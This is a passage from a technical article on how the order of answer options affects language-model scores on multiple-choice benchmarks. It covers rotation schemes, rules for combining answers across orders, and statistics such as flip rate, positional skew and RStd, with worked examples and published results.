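| First | Sydney | Canberra | Hobart | Perth |
| Second | Canberra | Perth | Sydney | Hobart |
| Third | Perth | Hobart | Canberra | Sydney |
| Fourth | Hobart | Sydney | Perth | Canberra |

Each city appears once at each position and once directly above each of the others. Statisticians call this a Williams square, and one exists for every even number of options. Its benefit for language models is probably modest, because Zheng and colleagues found that other sets of orders that also pair each letter with each option once reduced selection bias about as well as rotations.

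### What four rotations miss

Ok and colleagues compared the four rotations with all 24 orders, using eight models on four benchmarks. On average, the models changed their answer on 37.7% of items over the rotations and on 47.2% over all 24 orders. The second figure can't be lower, since the 24 orders include the rotations. But the combinations of model and benchmark ranked almost identically under both sets of orders, with a rank correlation of 0.997.

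The flip rate for rotations was also typical of balanced sets. Eleven other sets of four orders are balanced in the same way and, like the rotations, never include both an order and its reverse. Their flip rates ranged from 37.5% to 38.7%. Random sets of four orders gave 35.7%, perhaps because a random set often puts an option in the same position more than once.

Four rotations are less reliable for single items. About one in ten items that got the same answer in all four rotations did not keep that answer in another balanced set of four orders. Across six of the models, testing the four rotations identified 77% of the items that were answered correctly in some of the 24 orders and incorrectly in others.

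So rotations are a sensible default for comparing models. An evaluator who wants to say that a particular answer doesn't depend on order should run all 24 orders on that item. Running every order isn't feasible with ten options, but the evaluator can add the rotations of the reversed list, for 20 orders in total. Each option is then above every other option in half of the orders.

### Translating letters back into contents

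Before combining the responses, the evaluator has to translate their letters into contents, as with the Australian item. Let $p_\pi(r)$ be the probability that the model gives to the label at position $r$ when it sees the order $\pi$. Content $o_j$ is at position $\pi(j)$, so its probability in that order is

$$P_\pi(o_j) = p_\pi(\pi(j)).$$

The following mistakes are easy to make in the script.

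- **Reading the order backwards.** A script can store an order as the position of each content or as the content at each position. With Hobart, Sydney, Canberra and Perth at A to D, the first list is 2, 3, 4, 1 and the second is 4, 1, 2, 3. If the model answers C, the third entry of the second list correctly gives content 2, Canberra. The third entry of the first list gives content 4, Hobart. For a reversed list the two are identical, so a test that uses only reversals will miss this error.
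- **Reusing a stored response.** If a program saves responses under the item's number alone, it may return the first order's letter for all the others. The model then appears to repeat one letter whatever the options say.
- **Matching text to the wrong list.** Some models write out an answer instead of a letter. *MMBench* (2023), a benchmark of questions about images, first searches the response for a letter and, if that fails, asks GPT-4 which option it matches. GPT-4 returns "Z" if none fits. Whatever does the matching has to use the list from the same order.
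- **Averaging incomplete probabilities.** A model may give 95% of its probability to the letters in one order and 60% in another, with the rest on other words. Without rescaling each order to a total of one, the first order counts for more in a mean of probabilities. Also, some services return only the few most likely tokens, so with ten options some letters may have no value at all.

Two artificial answerers can catch most of these errors. One always chooses the content of the correct option, and the other always writes "A". Over all rotations, the first should score 100% and the second exactly $1/K$, because it chooses each option's content once. Both sets of answers should be generated separately from the script, using the list that the model would see.

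### Six ways to combine the answers

Let $S$ be the set of orders and $M$ their number. The first and last of these rules use the answer key to compute a score. The others give an aggregated answer, which the evaluator can compare with the key.

- **Mean accuracy** is the share of orders in which the model is right, or $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\pi \in S} \mathbf{1}[z(\pi) = c]$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise.
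- **Majority vote** gives the content that the model chose in the most orders.
- **Mean probability** gives the content with the highest value of $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\pi \in S} P_\pi(o_j)$.
- **Mean log-probability** gives the content with the highest value of $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\pi \in S} \log P_\pi(o_j)$.
- **The reversal product** gives the content with the highest value of $P_\pi(o_j) \times P_{\bar\pi}(o_j)$, where $\bar\pi$ is the reversal of $\pi$.
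- **All-or-nothing credit** is one if the model is right in every order and zero otherwise.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the reversal product ranks options the same way as the mean log-probability over two orders. A single very low probability greatly reduces an option's mean log-probability. Suppose one option gets 0.6 in three orders and 0.001 in the fourth, and another gets 0.3 in all four. The first has the higher mean probability, at 0.45 against 0.3, but the second has the higher mean log-probability, because the first option's geometric mean is only 0.12.

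Majority vote works when the model returns only text, but it needs a rule for ties. *MangaUB* (2024), a benchmark on understanding manga, counts an item as correct only if the right answer gets more votes than any other. Ok and colleagues describe breaking ties by the content of the options. Breaking them by position would bring back some of the order's influence.

If items have different numbers of options, the evaluator should average within each item before averaging across items. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) also tried counting every rotation as a separate question. Items with more options then counted more often, and some of them were easier, so the score sometimes rose above the ordinary single-order score.

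### All-or-nothing credit and CircularEval

*MMBench* introduced all-or-nothing credit over rotations under the name CircularEval. In its example, a model counts the apples in a picture and answers correctly in three of four rotations, so it gets no credit. The evaluator can save calls by stopping at the first mistake. A model that guesses at random then needs 1.33 calls per four-option item on average, while one that is always right needs all four. But stopping early leaves the other orders untested, so the evaluator can't calculate mean accuracy or hold a vote.

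On the development set, the rule lowered GPT-4V's score by 10.8 percentage points to 74.3% and OpenFlamingo v2's from 36.7% to 2.6%. It also widened the gap between two versions of LLaVA-v1.5 from 2.1 points to 4.7.

Goliakova and colleagues point out that mean accuracy doesn't show how consistent a model is across orders. A model can average 50% by being right under every order on half the items, or by being right under half the orders on every item. All-or-nothing credit gives the first model 50% and the second zero.

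However, the rule becomes stricter with every added option. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right in each order gets credit on 81% of four-option items but 60% of ten-option items. *MangaUB* added its majority vote for this reason, since some of its items have seven options. All-or-nothing scores therefore aren't comparable between four-option and ten-option benchmarks.

*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* found that model rankings were broadly the same under a single order and under all-or-nothing credit, and concluded that a single order is enough for a fair comparison. That may be true for models whose scores are far apart. But among the models Ok and colleagues tested, 15.4% of pairs swapped ranks between one rotation and another on the same benchmark.

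### A worked example

Suppose a model gives each city in the Australian item a score that doesn't depend on the order of the options: 1.0 for Canberra, 0.6 for Sydney, and 0 for Perth and Hobart. A bias toward the letter A adds 0.8 to whichever city is listed there. The model selects the city with the highest total.

| Order, A to D | Totals, A to D | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney, Canberra, Perth, Hobart | 1.4, 1.0, 0, 0 | Sydney |
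| Hobart, Sydney, Canberra, Perth | 0.8, 0.6, 1.0, 0 | Canberra |
| Perth, Hobart, Sydney, Canberra | 0.8, 0, 0.6, 1.0 | Canberra |
| Canberra, Perth, Hobart, Sydney | 1.8, 0, 0, 0.6 | Canberra |

The preference changes the answer only when it favors Sydney, the closest rival. To get probabilities, we raise $e$ to each total and divide by the sum of these powers for that order. The rules then give the following results.

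| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 0.75 |
| Majority vote | Canberra, by three votes to one |
| Mean probability | Canberra, 0.41 against 0.28 for Sydney |
| Mean log-probability | Canberra, ahead of Sydney by 0.4 |
| Reversal product, from the first order | Tie between Canberra and Sydney |
| All-or-nothing credit | 0 |

A single run in the original order would have scored zero on this item. The letter preference still lowers mean accuracy, but three of the aggregated answers remove its effect. Whether to report mean accuracy or the accuracy of an aggregated answer depends on how people will use the model.

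With a stronger preference for A, the vote ties but the averages still favor Canberra. If A adds 1.5, the model chooses A in every rotation, so each city gets one vote and mean accuracy falls to 0.25. Canberra still has the highest mean log-probability because it scores better away from A than the other cities do.

*Bits or permutations?* reports a case with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model that the researchers had compressed by rounding its weights to 4 bits. Asked which items would be most useful at home in a power failure, the model chose A in all four rotations. Averaging its probabilities across the rotations still put the right answer, flashlights and extra batteries, ahead by 0.38 to 0.24. The researchers picked this item partly because averaging worked on it, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

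### Why a letter preference cancels over all rotations

The example follows a simple model of the bias. Let $u_j$ be the model's score for content $o_j$, and let $b_r$ be its preference for the letter at position $r$. The log-probability of $o_j$ under the order $\pi$ is then

$$\log P_\pi(o_j) = u_j + b_{\pi(j)} - \log Z_\pi,$$

where $Z_\pi$ makes the probabilities in that order add up to one. Over all $K$ rotations, content $o_j$ is at each position exactly once. The average is therefore

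$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\pi} \log P_\pi(o_j) = u_j + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K} b_r - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\pi} \log Z_\pi.$$

The last two terms are the same for every content, so the content with the highest $u_j$ wins whatever the letter preferences are. In the example, each city gets an average bonus of 0.2. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) uses this argument for a system that picks one of three statements about an image by averaging each statement's score over three rotations. The derivation needs only a balanced set of orders, so it also applies to the neighbor-balanced square and to all 24 orders, but not to just two of the four rotations.

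Averaging probabilities cancels the same preference only approximately. In the example, Canberra would have a probability of 0.416 without any letter preference, but its mean over the rotations is 0.406. *BayesBench* (2026) proves that mean probability cancels the bias exactly if each position adds a fixed amount to the *probability* itself. That assumption can't hold for very confident answers, because if A adds 0.05, an option at 0.99 would reach 1.04.

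Both derivations assume that the preference doesn't depend on the options' content or order. If a model prefers A only when A holds a long option, or chooses Sydney more often when it is listed above Canberra, rotation may not cancel the effect.

Pinned options are another exception. Suppose "none of the above" stays at D and the evaluator rotates the other three options through A, B and C. Averaging across the rotations evens out the model's preferences among A, B and C, but a model that favors D will still favor "none of the above".

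### What a reversal cancels and what it leaves

Reversing the list moves an option's content from position $r$ to position $K + 1 - r$, so its total letter bonus in the reversal product is $b_r + b_{K+1-r}$. With four options, content that starts at A or D gets the bonuses for both A and D, and content that starts at B or C gets those for both B and C.

We can split every preference into two parts:

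$$b_r = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(b_r + b_{K+1-r}\right)}_{\text{same on mirrored letters}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(b_r - b_{K+1-r}\right)}_{\text{opposite on mirrored letters}}.$$

Adding the values for $r$ and $K+1-r$ doubles the first part and removes the second. A preference that declines steadily from A to D, such as 3, 1, −1, −3, therefore cancels completely, but a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones remains in full.

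A preference for A alone has both parts, which explains the tie in the example. Sydney is at A in the first order and at D in its reversal, so its total is 1.4 + 0.6 = 2.0. Canberra is at B and then at C, so its total is also 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0. If A added 0.9 instead of 0.8, Sydney would have the higher product across these two orders. Averaging log-probabilities over all four rotations would still give Canberra.

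Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial letter preferences to the models' scores on MMLU. Favoring A and B over C and D, or A and C over B and D, changed none of the product's answers, but favoring A and D over B and C had almost its full effect. On four-option benchmarks, about half of the models' own letter preferences, measured by standard deviation, was of the kind that the product does not cancel.

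The product still improves accuracy in practice. Wei and colleagues used it with GPT-3.5 on six benchmarks, reversing the option texts while keeping the letters in place. Accuracy was 2.3 to 4.6 points higher than the mean over the two orders. Ok and colleagues found an average gain of 2.8 points across their models on benchmarks with at least three options.

### Gains from four rotations in two small models

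*Bits or permutations?* measured the gain from rotations with Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on 1,200 questions from four benchmarks. The table shows the results at full precision, using the mean probability over four rotations.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one order | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| Accuracy, four rotations combined | 54.8% | 71.2% |
| Gain, from unrounded figures | 5.3 points | 3.8 points |
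| Changed answers, one order against another | 41.6% | 27.7% |
| Changed answers, four rotations against four reversed | 19.3% | 15.3% |

Most of the gain came from the second order, which added 3.5 points for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger one.

The average over all rotations is the same whichever rotation comes first, so changing the starting rotation can't show whether order still affects the answer. The researchers therefore compared the answer from the four rotations of the original list with the answer from the four rotations of the reversed list. These still differed on 15% to 19% of questions. A fixed letter preference should have mostly cancelled in both sets, so much of the remaining disagreement probably has other causes, such as which option comes directly after which.

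The choice between mean probability, mean log-probability and majority vote made little difference to accuracy. Mean log-probability left the fewest changed answers in all eight settings where the model still performed above chance. For the smaller model at 4 bits, 27.1% of answers changed with mean log-probability, compared with 31.0% with mean probability and 32.7% with majority vote.

These are very small models, and stronger ones have less to gain from combining orders. If a model chooses the same content in every order, that content wins the vote and has the highest average under both probability rules. Combining orders can therefore change the answer only on items where the model's choice depends on the order. If that happens on 2% of items, combining the orders can't raise accuracy by more than two percentage points over any one of them.

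## Measuring how far answers depend on order

Combining a model's answers to an item across orders hides how much they disagreed. To measure the disagreement, the evaluator needs a table of the model's choices, with a row for each item and a column for each order. Researchers calculate several statistics from this table, and a model can look steady on one and unsteady on another.

### Five statistics from the same answers

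An item *flips* if the model chooses options with different content across the orders tested. Otherwise it is *stable*. Ok and colleagues give an example from Phi-3-mini, a small open model. The question is what type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. The model answers A in all four rotations, which means it chooses heat, then electrical, solar and light, so the item flips.

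Let $f_i(r)$ be the share of the answers to item $i$ that are at position $r$. For the radiator item, this is 1 at A and 0 elsewhere. The average of $f_i(r)$ over all items is $f(r)$, and the average over only the flipping items is $g(r)$. The five statistics are:

- **Flip rate**, $F$: the share of items that flip.
- **Two-order disagreement**: the share of items on which the model chooses different contents in two particular orders. Wei and colleagues call it the *fluctuation rate* and compare an order with its reversal.
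- **Pooled standard deviation**: the standard deviation of $f(r)$ over the $K$ positions.
- **Positional skew**: the standard deviation of $g(r)$ over the $K$ positions.
- **RStd**: the standard deviation of $a_r$, the accuracy when the key is at position $r$.

Each standard deviation here divides by $K$, not by $K - 1$.

| Statistic | Needs the key? | What raises it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
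| Flip rate | No | Any change of content over the orders tested | Which positions the answers favor |
| Two-order disagreement | No | A change between the two orders | Changes that appear only in other orders |
| Pooled standard deviation | No | Uneven use of positions over the whole benchmark | Whether many items lean slightly or a few lean strongly |
| Positional skew | No | Uneven use of positions on the flipping items | How many items flip |
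| RStd | Yes | Accuracy that varies with the key's position | Changes from one wrong content to another |

Two-order disagreement can't exceed the flip rate if the flip rate covers both orders. But with three or more options, a reversal is not a rotation, so a model can keep its answer in every rotation and still change it when the list is reversed. Each additional order is also another chance for the answer to change. In the LSAT test, 25% to 30% of answers changed between two orders, so that figure isn't comparable with a flip rate over four or five rotations.

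### Why the pooled standard deviation is a product

Ok and colleagues show that under a balanced set of orders the pooled standard deviation equals the flip rate times the positional skew. The proof is short. If an item is stable, the model chooses the same content every time, and that content appears equally often at every position. Its answers are therefore spread evenly, and $f_i(r) = 1/K$. Stable items make up a share $1 - F$ of the benchmark and flipping items a share $F$, so

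$$f(r) = (1 - F)\,\frac{1}{K} + F\,g(r).$$

Subtracting $1/K$ from both sides gives

$$f(r) - \frac{1}{K} = F\left(g(r) - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

At every position, the deviation from an even share is $F$ times as large for all items as for the flipping items alone. The standard deviation scales in the same way:

$$\operatorname{SD}(f) = F \times \operatorname{SD}(g).$$

Suppose a model flips on 20% of four-option items, and its answers to those items are spread 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 over A to D. The deviations from 0.25 are 0.15 and three times −0.05, so the skew is

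$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2 + 3 \times 0.05^2}{4}} = \sqrt{0.0075} = 0.0866,$$

and the product is $0.2 \times 0.0866 = 0.0173$.

To confirm this directly, we add up all the answers. The stable items put $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.20$ of all answers at each position. The flipping items add 0.08 at A and 0.04 at each of the others. The totals are 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24, and their standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03^2 + 3 \times 0.01^2}{4}} = \sqrt{0.0003} = 0.0173.$$

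A second model might flip on only 4% of items but, like Phi-3-mini on the radiator question, always answer A on those. Its skew on those items is 0.433, the highest possible with four options, and $0.04 \times 0.433$ is also 0.0173. Its totals are again 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24. Someone who only counts letters can't tell these models apart, although order affects five times as many items in the first.

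The highest possible skew for $K$ options is $\sqrt{K-1}/K$, which is 0.5 for two options and 0.3 for ten, so it makes sense to compare skews only between benchmarks with the same number of options.

RStd can be split in a similar way if every item appears equally often with its key at each position. Let $C$ be the share of items that the model gets right in every order, and $h_r$ its accuracy on the flipping items when their key is at $r$. Then $a_r = C + F h_r$, because the position of the key doesn't change whether the model gets a stable item right. RStd, the standard deviation of $a_r$, is therefore $F \times \operatorname{SD}(h)$.

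With two options, $g$ and $h$ are identical, but with more they can differ. If a model switches between Sydney and Perth in the Australian item, the item flips and may add to the skew, but it adds nothing to RStd because both answers are wrong. In practice, $\operatorname{SD}(g)$ and $\operatorname{SD}(h)$ are closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across the models and benchmarks that Ok and colleagues tested.

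### How accuracy limits the flip rate

A model can't flip on many items if it is nearly always right. Over $N$ items and $K$ rotations it gives $NK$ answers, of which $NK(1 - A)$ are wrong, where $A$ is its accuracy averaged over all those orders. Each flipping item includes at least one wrong answer, since only one content is correct. The number of flipping items is therefore at most the number of wrong answers, and

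$$F \le K(1 - A).$$

With four options, this limit has no effect up to an accuracy of 75%, where it reaches 100%. Above that it falls quickly.

| Accuracy over all rotations | Highest possible flip rate, 4 options | Highest possible flip rate, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 40% | 100% |
| 98% | 8% | 20% |
| 99.5% | 2% | 5% |

Near-perfect accuracy on a benchmark thus partly guarantees a low flip rate, so the low rate is little evidence of how the model would behave on harder questions. Suppose one model is 98% accurate and flips on 3% of four-option items, while another is 99% accurate and flips on 2%. The second model flips less often, but its rate is half its maximum of 4%, while the first model's rate is three-eighths of its maximum of 8%. Without harder items, we can't tell which model is less sensitive to order.

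The skew also becomes unreliable when a model flips on few items. If it flips on 20 of 1,000, the skew depends on those 20 alone. Even if the model has no overall preference for a letter, chance would typically produce a skew of about 0.04 if it departs from its usual choice in only one of an item's four rotations, and about 0.10 if it picks the same letter in all four. A measured skew of 0.05 would therefore not be evidence of a preference.

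The flip rate $F$ limits how much a score can depend on order. Stable items are right in all the tested orders or wrong in all of them, so the accuracies under any two of those orders differ by at most $F$.

### What 41 models show about flips and skew

Ok and colleagues calculated these statistics for 41 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. They ran 446 of the 492 possible pairs of model and benchmark. For each item, they used every rotation of the options and took the letter with the highest probability as the answer.

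The flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95 over all the combinations. The correlation between skew and accuracy was only −0.33. Because accuracy limits the flip rate, the limit explains part of the first correlation and could explain all of it on the two-option benchmarks. But the correlation was still −0.88 on four-option benchmarks where accuracy was 75% or lower, a range in which the limit has no effect. It was also −0.94 when the researchers measured accuracy and the flip rate on different items.

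They then measured the gap between the probabilities of each item's two leading options in the original order. If we pick one flipping and one stable item at random, the flipping item has the smaller gap about 85% of the time in a typical combination. The same comparison gave 76% among items that the model got wrong in every order, where accuracy can't differ, so the gap doesn't merely separate hard items from easy ones. This is more direct evidence than Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had for their idea that order matters most when a model is uncertain between options, but it doesn't establish that the uncertainty causes the flips.

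The skew reflected the models' letter preferences instead. The researchers estimated each model's preference from 5% of the items and calculated the skew on the rest. Models with a more uneven preference had a larger skew, with a rank correlation of 0.50 after adjusting for accuracy. On four-option benchmarks, the typical cosine similarity between the estimated preference and the spread of the flipping answers was 0.87, where 1 means that both favor the same letters in the same proportions. The similarity was −0.10 after the researchers scrambled the letters of the estimated preference. Removing the estimated preference also lowered the skew but barely changed the flip rate.

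Because the two statistics behave differently, a comparison based on their product can mislead. The researchers compared base models with versions that had received further training, such as training to follow instructions. In 30% of these comparisons, the pooled standard deviation and the flip rate moved in opposite directions. The figure was 16% when they counted only cases where both changes were statistically clear. The further training usually reduced flipping, but the answers that still flipped could lean more strongly towards certain letters.

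The 41 models exclude closed ones, which can give different answers to the same prompt. The researchers tested three closed models separately on 535 MMLU items. One of them, GPT-6.1-sol, had a flip rate of 3.6% over four rotations. It changed an average of 1.6% of its answers between two different orders and 1.7% when given the same order twice, so its flip rate is not evidence that order had any effect.

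### When flip rate and RStd disagree

Hanna and Feng measured flip rate and RStd for four smaller models on the MMLU and ARC-Challenge questions they had searched for relational options. They ran every rotation at temperature zero. In one condition the model had to reply with only a letter, and in another it first reasoned briefly. The table gives the MMLU results, with accuracy and flip rate in percent and RStd in percentage points. Accuracy is for the original order only.

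| Model | Accuracy: letter only / reasoning | Flip rate: letter only / reasoning | RStd: letter only / reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 / 89.1 | 20.3 / 13.1 | 2.02 / 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 / 86.8 | 22.5 / 21.3 | 0.42 / 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 / 75.3 | 31.2 / 33.8 | 2.29 / 3.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 / 65.6 | 54.7 / 53.3 | 5.56 / 0.81 |

The results for Llama-3.1-8B show most clearly why one statistic isn't enough. With reasoning, its RStd fell from 5.56 to 0.81, but its flip rate hardly changed, from 54.74% to 53.25%, with a 95% interval for the difference of −4.6 to +1.6 points. More than half of its answers still changed, but someone who looked only at RStd would conclude that reasoning had nearly eliminated the model's sensitivity to order.

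By the product formula, dividing RStd by the flip rate gives $\operatorname{SD}(h)$, which fell from about 0.10 to 0.015. The improvement came because the model's accuracy on flipping items depended much less on the key's position, while the number of flipping items stayed about the same.

Some of those flips may come from random variation rather than order. Hanna and Feng also ran 100 of the MMLU questions four times in the same order. Llama-3.1-8B made the same choice all four times on 90 questions when it replied with only a letter, but on only 73 with reasoning. Random variation increased while the flip rate stayed level, which suggests that reasoning may have reduced the flips that order caused. The sample is too small to calculate by how much, and order and random variation can both affect the same question. Qwen2.5-7B's flip rate rose slightly with reasoning, but this may also reflect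 random variation, because its repeatable answers fell from 99 to 79 out of 100.

In the letter-only condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini changed their answers on similar shares of MMLU items, but GPT-4.1 mini's RStd was almost five times as high. Haiku's changed answers had little overall effect on its accuracy at any one position.

The two statistics can even move in opposite directions. In one two-stage method, the model answers without seeing the options, then picks the option that best matches its answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the method lowered the flip rate from 54.7% to 49.4% but raised RStd from 5.56 to 8.81. The comparison isn't entirely clean because the two conditions used different hosted versions of the model. The researchers also kept the first-stage answer when they rotated the options, so random variation in that answer couldn't produce a flip. For GPT-4.1 mini,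 the method lowered the flip rate from 20.3% to 12.6% and RStd from 2.02 to 0.45, without a clear change in accuracy.

Flip rates were lower on the easier ARC-Challenge questions. In the letter-only condition, they ranged from 6.1% for GPT-4.1 mini to 30.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, and RStd ranged from 0.18 to 2.26.

### RStd from a single order

Hanna and Feng calculated these RStd values over all the rotations, so every item appears once with its key at each position. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced RStd, calculated it from one order. They first considered counting the chosen letters but rejected this because a benchmark may place its keys unevenly. For example, Wei and colleagues report that 22.6%, 26.5%, 26.5% and 24.4% of the keys in the ARC items they used were at A, B, C and D respectively. In that order, a model that had no preference for any letter and got every item right would have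 a pooled standard deviation of 0.0165, almost as high as those of the two models in the worked example.

RStd avoids this problem because it compares accuracy across positions instead of the number of answers at each. But when each item is tested in only one order, the accuracy at each position comes from different items, so it also reflects how hard those items are.

Hanna and Feng show this directly with a method in which the model sees one option at a time, without a letter, and scores how likely that option is to be correct. Position can't affect these scores, yet the single-order RStd on MMLU was between 2.26 and 3.55 for the four models. For GPT-4.1 mini it was 3.20, higher than the 2.02 that the same model had over all rotations when it saw the positions.

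Part of the reason is that relational keys, which a model can't judge properly without the other options, are clustered at D. GPT-4.1 mini scored 77.4% on items with their key at D and between 83.5% and 86.6% on the rest. Without the relational keys, its accuracy at D rises to 82.6%.

Chance also contributes to RStd. With about 285 items for each position and an accuracy of 82.5%, each of the four accuracies has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so we would expect an RStd of about 2 even if all four groups were equally hard on average. Rotating the options removes both problems, because the accuracy at every position then comes from the same items.

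### Pinned options

The proof relies on the answers to a stable item being spread evenly across positions, which is no longer true when an option is pinned. Suppose "none of the above" stays at D while the other three contents rotate through A, B and C. If the model always chooses "none of the above", all its answers to the item are at D. If it always chooses one of the other contents, a third of its answers are at each of A, B and C. The item is stable in both cases, but it makes the totals uneven.

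Ok and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the unevenness that stable items cause. For a stable item $i$, let $u_i(r)$ be the share of its orders in which the chosen content is at position $r$. The correction is

$$b(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{stable}}\left(u_i(r) - \frac{1}{K}\right),$$

and the identity then holds again for any set of orders:

$$\operatorname{SD}(f - b) = F \times \operatorname{SD}(g).$$

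The evaluator needs the orders and the model's choices, but not the answer key, to calculate $b$. Every item must have the same weight in $f$, even though an item with a pinned option has three rotations and an ordinary one has four.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 four-option items have a pinned last option. The model's answers are stable on all 100 of these items. It chooses the pinned option on 55 and another option on 45. Of the other 900 items, it changes its answer on 200, with the same spread of answers as before.

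| | A | B | C | D | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, $f$ | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.0200 |
| Due to stable items, $b$ | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.03 | |
| Corrected, $f - b$ | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.0173 |

In the uncorrected totals, the model appears biased toward both the first and last options. After the correction, only the bias toward A remains, and the standard deviation is again 0.2 × 0.0866.

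The researchers tested the correction on random sets of four orders, which are usually unbalanced too. When each item had its own random set, the uncorrected pooled standard deviation typically differed from the product by about 16%. The correction reduced the difference to rounding error in every case.

But it doesn't remove the effect of pinning from the items that flip. If a model switches between two options that rotate through A, B and C, it never answers D on that item, which biases $g$ away from D regardless of the model's letter preferences. RStd has a similar problem, because a key pinned at D is never at A, B or C. The evaluator should therefore calculate the skew and RStd from the freely shuffled items, and report the flip rate of the items with pinned options separately.

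Items that keep their original order can't flip, so the flip rate should exclude them. If 70 of 1,000 items keep their order and the model flips on 200 of the others, its flip rate is 200/930, or 21.5%, not 20%.

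## Finding out why an answer changed

If a model chooses Canberra in one order and Sydney in another, the item counts towards the flip rate, whatever the reason. The model may prefer a certain letter or position, its answers may vary at random, the shuffle may have made the question invalid, or the model may have learned the published order in training. These explanations lead to different predictions, which the evaluator can test.

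| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Repeat the question in the same order, as often as in the reordering test | Answers change about as often when nothing moves |
| Damaged item | Work out which options are correct in each order | The new choice is defensible, or no option is fully correct |
| Memorized original order | Compare the published order with others that keep the key in the same place | The published order has higher accuracy than its matched orders |
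| Preference for a position or letter | Estimate the preference on half the items and test it on the rest | Changed answers favor the predicted places |

Random variation and damaged items should be checked first, because both can distort the other two tests.

### Random variation between runs

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* has an unusually thorough control for random variation. Jev is a proprietary model from TypeSafe that assigns probabilities to a list of options instead of writing an answer. The researchers tested two versions of Jev, 12 models built to behave like it, and six ordinary language models on 1,700 graduate-level and law exam questions with four to 32 options.

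Each model answered every question eight times: in the original order, in reverse order and in six random orders. It also answered every question eight times in the original order, with the first request shared by both conditions. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong at least once in the later requests.

| Model | Same order, eight requests | Eight presentations, reordered | Difference, points |
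|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 9.2 | 27.0 | 17.8 |
| Jev 1.14 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32.3 | 35.9 | 3.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42.1 | 48.0 | 5.9 |
| AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1 | 0 | 23.2 | 23.2 |

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next lost more correct answers than Jev when the options were reordered, but it lost nearly as many when they stayed in the original order. The reordered column alone therefore doesn't show that it is more sensitive to order than Jev. AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, one of the Jev imitations, repeated its choice on every question in the original order, so random variation is a poor explanation for its losses under reordering.

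The pattern was similar for all changed answers, right or wrong. Reordering raised the share of questions with a changed answer by 25.8 percentage points for Jev 1.13 and 25.9 for Jev 1.14, with 95% intervals of about two points either way. The increase was 2.1 to 7.2 points for the six ordinary language models and 36.3 to 68.5 points for the 12 imitations.

The reordered condition and the repeated condition need the same number of requests. If a model departs from its usual answer 3% of the time regardless of order, two requests will disagree on about 6% of items, but at least one of eight will differ from the usual answer on about 22%. An evaluator who compared eight orders with only two repeats of one order would wrongly attribute the extra changes to reordering.

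An evaluator may not be able to run eight requests per condition. The researchers also compared three requests in the original order with three requests in different orders, using the original and every possible pair of the others. Jev's excess was still 18.5 to 21.7 points, compared with 0.6 to 6.6 for the ordinary models.

The repeats should use the same questions as the reordering test, because random variation depends on the questions. GPT-6.1-sol gave the same answer to all eight identical requests on only 82.0% of these questions. In Ok and colleagues' test on MMLU, it changed 1.7% of its answers between two identical requests. Part of the gap comes from comparing eight requests rather than two, but these questions are also newer and harder than MMLU's.

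Subtracting one rate from the other can understate the effect of order. If a model's answer to a question varies between runs in the original order and is also affected by reordering, the question can count toward both rates and cancel out.

To find out why the answer to a single item changed, the evaluator has to run every order several times. Suppose the evaluator runs each rotation of the Australian item ten times. If the model picks Canberra about six times out of ten in every rotation, the changes look random. If it picks Canberra every time in three rotations and never in the fourth, the order is almost certainly the cause.

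### Damaged items

Repeating the original order can't identify items damaged by reordering, because their answers also change only when the options move. But the evaluator can count these items to set an upper limit on the number of flips they could explain.

Hanna and Feng rotated all 1,140 of their MMLU items and don't mention repairing or excluding the 78 (6.8%) that had relational options. GPT-4.1 mini flipped on 231 items (20.3%). Even if all 78 relational items flipped, and only because rotation damaged their options, they would account for about a third of the flips. At least 153 of the other 1,062 items must have flipped, so the flip rate without relational items is at least 14.4%.

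If a share $d$ of the items is relational and the flip rate is $F$, the relational items can explain at most $d/F$ of the flips. This limit is about 12% for Llama-3.1-8B, which flipped on more than half of the items. It is 21% for GPT-4.1 mini on ARC-Challenge, where 15 items are relational and the model flipped on about 71.

This limit is less informative for steadier models. If a model flips on 3% of MMLU, relational items could account for every flip. The evaluator should then calculate separate flip rates for relational and ordinary items, and read the relational items that flipped. Some of these changes may be correct, as in the prime-number example. The evaluator can also run the repaired item in the orders that its repair allows. If the flips stop, damage is the likely cause, although the model also has fewer chances to change its answer when there are fewer orders.

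The effect on the *score* is usually smaller than the share of damaged items:

$$\text{loss} = \text{share of damaged items} \times \text{share of damaged orders} \times \text{fall in accuracy}.$$

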